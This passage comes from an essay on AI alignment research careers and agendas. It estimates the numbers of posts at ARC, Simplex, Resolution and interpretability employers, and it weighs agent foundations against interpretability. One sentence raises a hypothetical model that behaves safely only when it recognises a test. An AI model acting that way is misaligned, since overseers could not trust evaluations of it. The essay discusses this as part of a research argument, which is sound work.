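| Reverse-engineering networks | about 80 | 100+ | 122 (all interpretability) | 100–200 |
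| Sparse autoencoders | – | 10–50 | – | 50–100 |
| Timaeus, later all developmental interpretability | 10 | 10+ | 8 (Timaeus) | 10–50 |
| Simplex, later all work on the geometry of representations | – | 1–10 | 2 (Simplex) | 10–50 |
| Causal abstraction | – | 1–10 | – | 10–30 |
| ARC's heuristic arguments | – | 1–10 | 4 | 1–10 |
| Kosoy's theory | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Dovetail | – | 2 | 5 | – |

The reviewers acknowledge that these figures are rough. They used only public information and spent about an hour on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and about two hours on each in 2025. Arb Research also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, but this upper limit gives little indication of the number of posts.

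People at two of the organisations have supplied better numbers than the reviewers did. The reviewers gave Timaeus 10 FTE in 2023 and "10+?" in 2024, while Timaeus itself reported growing from four people to eight by early 2025. The reviewers may have included collaborators at universities. They originally listed Dovetail at 1–10, until Alex Altair, who runs it, commented that the right figure was 2, averaged over 2024. The midpoint of the original range is almost three times his figure.

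Adding up the entries compounds such errors. Nine of the theory agendas in the 2024 review have the range 1–10, so together they could represent anywhere from 9 to 90 FTE. Some people are also listed under several entries. Eric Michaud, for example, appears under sparse autoencoders, concept-based interpretability and Tegmark's group. The 2025 review's *Methodology* acknowledges this overlap, so the 2025 ranges for reverse engineering and sparse autoencoders can't be added to give a total of 150 to 300 FTE for the two areas.

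Comparisons between years are also unreliable. The 2025 review has about 800 links to research, up from about 300 the year before, partly because the field grew and partly because the reviewers looked harder. They also began to define agendas more by the type of solution and less by the people behind it, so an entry called *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability* replaced one for Timaeus alone. The new entry lists 12 pieces of research by 36 different people, but only nine of them worked on the five pieces with Jesse Hoogland or Daniel Murfet as an author. Many of the others seem to study how language models learn but not to use singular learning theory. The rise from "10+?" to 10–50 is therefore poor evidence that jobs in singular learning theory multiplied.

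An FTE isn't necessarily a well-paid job, either. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists publicly announced funding for 2023–24 of $60,000 for Dovetail and $123,000 for Kosoy's programme. If they had no other money, that comes to about $37,000 for each of the five FTE they had between them, even if the grants covered only one year. ARC had $1.7 million for a team of about the same size.

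The two sources do agree on the trend. The compiler of the 2025 count fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to the number of technical safety staff, and the reviewers put the field's growth at around 20%. At 20% a year, a field doubles in a little under four years.

### A low and a high total

We estimate how many mathematical posts the newer programmes have created since late 2020, when MIRI began cutting its alignment research. Nearly all the relevant employers started in 2021 or later, so the number of posts they had in September 2026 is a reasonable measure of what the field gained.

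The total number of posts is very different depending on which ones are counted. A strict count would include only posts that are mainly theory. A generous count would also include posts that require strong mathematics but consist mostly of experiments, along with some of the jobs at interpretability companies.

| Employer | Strict | Generous | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 5 | 5 | All full-time researchers |
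| Resolution's agent foundations team | 5 | 5 | Everyone on the team |
| Rest of Resolution | 3 | 23 | One-eighth of 25 people, or three-quarters of 30 |
| Simplex | 2 | 7 | The founders only, or all seven known researchers |
| Dovetail and Orthogonal | 3 | 6 | Dovetail has 2 or 5, Orthogonal has 1 |
| Gradient Institute | 0 | 1 | Liam Carroll's post |
| Interpretability employers | 0 | 34 | None, or a quarter of 134 |
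| **Total** | **18** | **81** | |

Resolution's figures depend on guesses about how many people it had outside its agent foundations team and how many of them do theory. It had nearly 30 staff in August, which may have included the five agent foundations researchers, whose team Jeremy Gillen announced around the start of September. That leaves either 25 or 30 other people. Timaeus's job advertisements are the only guide to how many of them do theory. Of the eight posts it advertised with stated numbers, one was for a theorist and two were for engineers. The strict rule therefore counts one-eighth of the staff, and the generous rule counts everyone except engineers. The strict result is probably too low because it doesn't account for the theorists who came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and the generous result is probably too high because some of the staff must be managers or work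 in operations.

The estimate for interpretability employers starts from the 122 FTE in the 2025 count. Removing Timaeus and Simplex, which have their own rows, leaves 112, and a year's growth at 20% brings that to about 134. Anthropic, OpenAI and Goodfire didn't name mathematics as a suitable degree in their advertisements, so none of these posts count under the strict rule. Under the generous rule, a quarter do, but no survey supports that fraction. Counting another tenth of the posts would add about 13. Treating all 45 safety posts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI as additional interpretability posts would raise the generous total by 11.

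The table omits the 5–10 FTE that the 2025 review gives for AISI's work on mathematical guarantees, because the review lists Geoffrey Irving among the researchers and he now works at Resolution, so including them could count him twice. It also omits trainees on stipends and ARC's visiting researchers, because their places last only weeks or months, and university researchers whose posts would probably exist anyway. The postdoctoral positions at the Fields Institute arguably belong in the table, but the advertisements don't say how many there are.

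Without the interpretability employers, the range is 18 to 47. This is the fairer comparison with MIRI, because MIRI's posts required advanced mathematics and most interpretability jobs don't. Subtracting the 10 posts that MIRI closed leaves a net gain of 8 to 37. The conclusion that posts increased holds under most reasonable changes to the assumptions, but not all. If MIRI had cut 20 mathematical posts since 2020, for example, the strict total of 18 would be two short of replacing them.

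The gain also came late. In the 2025 count, ARC had 4 FTE, Timaeus 8 and Simplex 2. The strict rule would include all four people at ARC, one at Timaeus, two at Simplex, and three at Dovetail and Orthogonal combined, for a total of 10, the same as the number of posts MIRI had closed. Five of the eight posts added in the following year are in Resolution's agent foundations team. So under the strict rule, most of the net gain comes from one employer's decision to hire for the older kind of research.

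The number of posts in agent foundations itself has not fully recovered. If we use Altair's figure for Dovetail, there were about 15 before MIRI's team left (10 at MIRI, 2 at CORAL, 2 at Dovetail and 1 at Orthogonal). The total then fell to 5, and Resolution's team has raised it to 10.

### Fifteen careers

These totals don't show who got the jobs. Public profiles, papers and announcements show fairly clearly what 15 researchers at ARC, Simplex and Resolution mainly worked on before. These 15 make up roughly a third of the three organisations' combined staff.

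| Main earlier field | Researchers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations or something close to it | Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Jeremy Gillen (all Resolution) | 4 |
| Mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science | Victor Lecomte, Mike Winer (ARC); Paul Riechers (Simplex); Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland (Resolution) | 5 |
| Machine learning, including interpretability | Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Wilson Wu (ARC); Geoffrey Irving, Kaarel Hänni (Resolution) | 5 |
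| Neuroscience | Adam Shai (Simplex) | 1 |

Several people could go in more than one row. Hilton's PhD in set theory would have suited MIRI very well, but he later worked at OpenAI, and the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists him among those who had left. Much of Christiano's research was on machine learning, but he also co-wrote the paper with Mihály Bárász and others on programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code. The 2025 review lists Gillen for corrigibility, which concerns AI systems that accept correction and which MIRI also worked on. Hoogland and Riechers both trained at MATS, but a placement of a few months hardly counts as an earlier career.

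All four people in the top row work on the same team, which Resolution set up to do agent foundations. None of the ten researchers in the sample who aren't on that team came mainly from agent foundations, though Christiano had done some. The sample therefore contains no clear case of someone who lost a job like those at MIRI and then retrained for singular learning theory, computational mechanics or heuristic arguments. Hänni moved in the opposite direction, having published on the mathematics of interpretability before he joined the agent foundations team.

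If a quarter of the posts outside that team had gone to former agent foundations researchers, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 6% of the time. The actual sample isn't random, because seven of the 15 people founded or help to lead their organisations, which makes them more likely to have detailed public biographies. Junior staff may have followed different routes. Garrett Baker, who trained under John Wentworth before turning to singular learning theory, is one possible example.

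The sample also misses people who found work at AI companies. Arb Research names Evan Hubinger, formerly of MIRI, as the head of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team. He has a secure position in alignment, but it isn't one of the mathematical posts in the table of employers.

People who would once have joined MIRI but never had the chance are harder to trace. A logician who finished her PhD in 2025 and went straight to ARC would appear in the mathematics row, not the agent foundations row. The mathematics row may therefore include some people MIRI would have recruited in 2015, but we can't assume that MIRI would have recruited everyone in it. Murfet and Riechers, for example, were not obviously waiting for a job at MIRI. Murfet already had tenure, and Riechers came to alignment largely because someone went looking for academics like him.

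A staff list omits the people who wanted a job and didn't get one. Suppose that 40 mathematicians wanted the kind of job MIRI used to offer, and five of them now work at the three organisations. If only ten had wanted such a job, the staff biographies would look the same, but the success rate would be 50% instead of 12.5%. Measuring the success rate would require starting with a list of people who may have wanted such jobs, such as everyone who attended MIRI's research workshops in the 2010s, and finding out where each of them works now.

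## Whether the new work answers the questions agent foundations asked

Even if all 40 of those hypothetical mathematicians had found jobs, the research MIRI would have paid them to do might still have gone undone. Four of the questions agent foundations asked are specific enough to compare with newer work: how an AI's concepts correspond to ours, what makes a system an agent, whether an AI's goals would survive changes it makes to itself, and what to believe about unproved mathematical claims.

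### How an AI's concepts correspond to ours

Suppose people want an AI to reduce the number of people with malaria. The AI can't observe this number directly, only reports, images and other data. The usual mathematical models of agents define goals in terms of such observations. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy calls this mismatch the problem of value ontology.

One workaround is to average over what the world might be like, given what the AI has seen. Suppose every report shows no cases, but the AI thinks there is a 10% chance that the reports are false and a million people are ill. The average is 100,000 cases, which is wrong whether the reports are true or false. So a theorem that the AI does well by this average doesn't guarantee that it does well in the actual world. Two AIs with different sensors would also have goals about different things, so nobody could say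 whether their goals agreed.

Interpretability has contributed more to this question than to the other three. An AI with a goal about malaria presumably has an internal representation of malaria, and researchers can now look for such representations. Sparse autoencoders and Anthropic's J-space method find directions that match recognisable concepts, and changing those directions can change what a model does. MIRI had no comparable evidence in 2014.

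But these methods are best at finding concepts that people already have. The J-space method attaches a word to every direction, so it can't properly label a concept that nobody has named. An SAE might find one, but the researcher would have to guess its meaning from examples and could easily settle for the nearest familiar idea. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim warns against treating a machine's concepts as if they were ours. She wants people to learn the reasoning behind moves such as AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised professional Go players in 2016. They can't do that if they assume the machine thinks about the game as they do.

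More training can also change a model's concepts. A direction that tracks malaria might come to track something slightly different, and the AI's goal would change with it. Agent foundations researchers wanted a way to specify a goal that would survive such changes, and a list of a model's current features doesn't provide one.

### What counts as an agent

Kosoy describes an agent informally as a system that builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to plan towards goals. She wants a mathematical definition that applies to people and to AIs that nobody designed as agents.

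Any behaviour can count as the perfect pursuit of some goal. A rock, for example, perfectly achieves the goal of lying still. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann used this kind of example to argue that observers essentially can't work out a system's goal from its behaviour alone, though Kosoy disagrees. One natural fix is to compare how long it takes to describe the goal and the behaviour. "Win at chess" is far shorter than a description of what a chess program does in billions of positions, but "lie still" is no shorter than a description of what the rock does.

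Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed scoring a system by the reward it would collect on average across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. But the score can vary greatly with the programming language used to measure simplicity. It also assumes that the system receives its reward as an observation, whereas a person can care about things she'll never observe, such as malaria in a country she'll never visit.

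Simplex's research bears on half of Kosoy's description by showing that networks can build a model of the process behind their data. The networks it studies only predict, so they have no plans to examine. Elliott and colleagues went further by studying a network that acts in a small grid. They could tell when its strategy changed, but not whether the strategy amounted to pursuing a goal.

Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, interpretability researchers can look inside the system, but they still need to know what to look for. A network might have a single representation of its goal that controls its plans, or it might have thousands of habits that together look purposeful. Many people would say humans are closer to the second description. Neither an SAE nor a learning coefficient provides a rule for deciding which description fits a network.

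### Goals that survive self-modification

MIRI wanted to know when an AI could justifiably trust a successor it had designed, and interpretability has no real equivalent of this question. Developmental interpretability comes closest because it studies how a network changes during training, but gradient descent makes those changes, and the network doesn't have to decide whether to accept them.

Researchers could use interpretability to check that each new AI's goals seem the same as its predecessor's. Suppose each generation has an independent 1% chance of an undetected change. The chance that the original goals have survived is 96% after four generations, which might be good enough if people reconsider the whole arrangement at that point, but only 37% after 100. Keeping it at 99% over 100 generations would require a rate of about one undetected change in 10,000 generations, which nobody could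 confirm by testing a few models. This is a reason to want a theorem that covers every successor.

The people still looking for one are theorists. Resolution's agent foundations team studies when one agent can trust another. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy proposes a theory of "metacognitive agents", which can reason about their own reasoning. Kosoy expects the theory to give a mathematical account of AI that repeatedly improves itself.

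### Beliefs about unproved claims

Research on logical uncertainty has successors outside agent foundations, chiefly ARC's work on heuristic arguments. Kosoy and Alex Appel have also connected logical uncertainty to their theory of infra-Bayesianism.

Suppose that in a long sequence of bits, every second bit is 0, and the rest come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give a probability to every bit, so all the hypotheses the agent can handle may be wrong about the complicated bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be limited to the claim that every second bit is 0. It is the set of all probability distributions that satisfy this claim, and the agent judges each action by its worst expected result across the set. If a bet costs 40 cents and pays a dollar when the next bit is 0, the agent takes it on the predictable bits and gains 60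 cents each time. It refuses the same bet on the complicated bits, because at worst it would lose 40 cents.

*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa Kosoy, presents infra-Bayesianism as a way to handle worlds that an agent can't fully describe. These include worlds with other agents in them, which connects the theory to MIRI's decision puzzles. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second box, containing $1,000, on the table. An agent can't simulate a predictor that is simulating the agent, because the simulations would never end. In *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy told Petillo that she had shown that infra-Bayesian agents act optimally in problems like this one.

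*Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (2025) brings the theory closer to logical induction. In its algorithm, hypotheses bet against each other and gain influence when they predict well, much as traders do in a logical inductor's market. The agent balances acting on the resulting beliefs against exploring to improve them. Appel and Kosoy proved limits on how much reward the agent loses while it learns. They were encouraged that two theories that grew out of logical uncertainty fit together, but they think a fuller treatment will require metacognition. Theorists are therefore still working on this question, with little help from people who study trained networks.

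### The streetlight objection

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth says he thinks most alignment researchers choose problems they can make progress on over problems that humanity's survival depends on. He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. This would explain any neglect of the questions agent foundations asked, though the loss doesn't matter much if researchers neglected those questions because they were unimportant.

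His main explanation is selection. In his example, Alice works on how to get an AI to report what it knows, even when someone has tampered with the sensors people would use to check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for AI governance. Bob works on debate between AIs, produces some small results, stays enthusiastic and keeps his funding.

To see how strong this effect could be, suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems. Each year, half of those on hard problems give up, compared with a tenth of those on easy ones. After three years, about six people are left on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones. This would happen whether or not the easy problems were worth solving, as Wentworth acknowledges. So interpretability's popularity is poor evidence that it is useful, but the selection argument doesn't show that it is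 useless. Wentworth takes that part of his case as given and refers readers to earlier essays.

According to a critical review of Wentworth's essay, much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible attention to what researchers can achieve. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the keys are in the park and a 5% chance that they are under the streetlight. If the keys are in the place searched, the search succeeds 1% of the time in the park and 80% of the time under the light. Searching under the light is then about four times as likely to find them. Wentworth's drunk, however, knows that he lost his keys in the park, so searching elsewhere has no chance. The disagreement therefore depends on whether research on current networks has any realistic chance of contributing to a solution for much more capable ones.

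Wentworth adds a psychological explanation, in which people glimpse a hard problem, see no way to start, and turn away without quite noticing. This is difficult to test because he expects them to rationalise choosing the easier work whatever anyone says to them. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* argued instead that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach would also fail. Researchers could compare these explanations by asking people why they left agent foundations and checking whether they left before or after MIRI's announcements.

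Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc and letting them form a mostly separate community. He thinks physicists often see how to approach the hard problems when others don't. He names the people at Iliad's conference as an example, and Iliad promotes singular learning theory and computational mechanics alongside agent foundations. His objection therefore probably applies less to the mathematical programmes than to most of the work at large AI companies.

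In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the logical induction paper, warns that people who discuss only "nice, empirical, mathematical things" are under the streetlight too. In the comments, he compares alignment to reaching the moon with ancient Greek technology. He likens most current alignment research to making better sketches of the moon, and some interpretability to learning to grind stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes and then to camera lenses. He compares most agent foundations research to mathematicians playing around, which leads towards the calculus a moon mission needs but takes an extremely long time.

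By this standard, agent foundations doesn't answer its own questions quickly enough either. Benson-Tilsen suspects that a faster approach exists but doesn't know what it is. He acknowledges that he offers his advice without evidence, so it is more a statement of his position than an argument for it. His position assumes that a dangerous AI will differ from today's models in ways that matter. Interpretability methods would weaken it if they were built on one kind of network and kept working on very different kinds, or if they found a concept that was new to people but that people could then learn. If the methods failed whenever a model came to think about something in a new way, that would support his position. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* is also critical of modern AI engineering, but it credits interpretability researchers with helping lay the foundation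 for a future science of artificial minds.

### How theorists find their mistakes

Critics of agent foundations direct the objection back at it. They argue that a proof shows that a conclusion follows from some definitions, but not that the definitions describe any real AI. Many elegant models of a complicated system will look plausible but miss what matters, and researchers usually need experiments to tell which ones do. The critics consider Einstein's success with thought experiments a misleading precedent, because people forget the beautiful theories that turned out to describe nothing, and because astronomers did eventually test Einstein's theories.

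Some theorists say they can't experiment on powerful agents because none exist yet. But humans and current AI systems already behave like agents in some respects. If a theory of agency has no implications for either, it is hard to see why it should fit the first very powerful AI, which may be just as messy.

Still, theorists can detect some errors without experiments. Kosoy, for example, uses a password game to refute the natural guess that an agent's losses while learning should depend mainly on how much information it has to learn. The agent enters 30 bits, gets a reward if they are all correct, and otherwise has to start again. Finding the password by trial and error takes more than 500 million attempts on average, even though it contains only 30 bits of information. Benson-Tilsen similarly recommends that researchers repeatedly propose complete designs for a safe AI and then look for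 the fundamental reason each one fails.

Such counterexamples can expose a bad theorem or definition, but they can't show that the theorist has left out something important about real systems. The best evidence that theory can pass a test against real systems comes from outside agent foundations. Simplex's theory predicted that a transformer would need two attention heads for certain processes, and experiments confirmed it. A similar prediction is hard to derive from logical induction, whose guarantees apply only in the long run.

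*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* goes further and predicts that alignment will succeed as deep learning did, through experiments, intuition and crude tricks rather than sophisticated theory. This assumes that alignment researchers will get equally good feedback. An engineer who tries a trick to make a model predict better can see the same day whether the loss falls. But a trick that makes a model safe can give the same results as one that makes it behave well only when it recognises a test. Interpretability might eventually let researchers tell the two apart, which would make the experimental approach much more promising.

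### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's own research programme tries to combine theorems with tests on existing systems. It concerns natural abstractions, which are concepts that many different minds would arrive at because of how the world is arranged. For example, a chemist can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking the individual molecules, because their details hardly affect anything at a distance. If most useful concepts are summaries of this kind, an AI that predicts the world well should have many of our concepts.

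A coin example shows why this might be true. Someone secretly picks a coin that lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, and tosses it 200 times. Alice explains the results by the coin's bias. Once she knows the bias, the first 100 tosses don't help her predict the rest. She can also work out the bias from either half of the tosses, with less than a 1 in 40,000 chance of being wrong.

Now suppose that an AI predicts the tosses exactly as well as Alice but explains them by some other hidden quantity, B. Given B, the two halves are independent. Each half also reveals the bias, so if the bias were still uncertain given B, the halves would be correlated. Anyone who knows B must therefore know the bias, apart from a tiny error, which means that B contains Alice's concept and possibly other information.

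The argument doesn't depend on whether the AI is a transformer, which is what agent foundations researchers wanted from a theory. But it assumes that the AI makes the same predictions as Alice and that it uses a quantity like B. It also leaves open whether anyone could find the bias inside B, and whether the AI uses the bias as a separate concept when it plans.

Critics object that in 1600 nobody had a precise concept of temperature or entropy, although people had much the same brains as today. This is consistent with the argument, because people in 1600 couldn't predict the behaviour of gases as well as a modern chemist can. But it suggests that two minds may share concepts only once they are about equally good at predicting something, and that an AI that predicts much better than we do could have many concepts we lack.

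The evidence from networks is mixed. About half of the groups that Gordon and colleagues found in one language model matched SAE features from another. But small networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group used different representations depending on their random starting points. A stronger test would use the theory to predict a specific concept, then look for it in several very different kinds of network that all predict the data well. If some of those networks lacked the concept, that would count heavily against the theory.

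*Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* warns researchers who want to work this way against never turning their ideas into anything measurable, and against choosing a convenient measurement before they have worked out what to measure. Judging SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations looks like the second mistake.

### The learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy has stayed closer to pure theory. Her agenda starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. The agent considers every computable world, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, and it has other defects that Kosoy wants to repair one at a time.

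One defect is that standard theories of learning assume every mistake is reversible, which is an uncomfortable assumption to make about advanced AI. Without it, no agent can guarantee that it will learn the right action. If action A leads permanently to a good outcome and action B to a bad one in one possible world, and the reverse is true in another, the agent's first attempt fixes the outcome before it can learn which action is right.

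Kosoy argues that theory is needed because measurements of current systems can't safely be extended to future ones without an explanation of why they hold. A trend may change suddenly without any warning in the data. She also told Petillo that AI is unusually well suited to theory because algorithms are mathematical objects, which researchers can study without collecting data. This is less convincing for deep learning, where an algorithm's success depends on regularities in the real world that, as she admits, nobody can yet describe mathematically. Her argument would be stronger if theorists found such a description and used it to predict when a trained network would fail.

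She sees three ways the theory could become useful. Researchers might combine it with a future theory of deep learning, use it to design new kinds of AI that they understand from the start, or design practical systems by analogy with simpler ones whose safety they can prove. The first would bring her work closer to singular learning theory, whose researchers she praised for working more closely with experimenters. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes Watanabe's book on the subject.

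All three take time. Kosoy told Petillo that she expected dangerous AI to be decades away, which is one reason she didn't follow MIRI into policy work. If it is two or three years away, as Geoffrey Irving estimates, her agenda will probably matter only if governments delay AI development or AI systems speed up the mathematics. Adding researchers may not help much. *A note about differential technological development* argues that many people can observe current systems at once, whereas theoretical work may have to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with an unfinished framework.

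Kosoy rejects this for her own programme, which she says has many problems that people could work on in parallel. She has had little chance to test the claim. She reported that her two-person group, CORAL, had spent about $400,000 in a year, funded by several donors including MIRI. She raised nothing when she asked for donations on Manifund to hire a third researcher.
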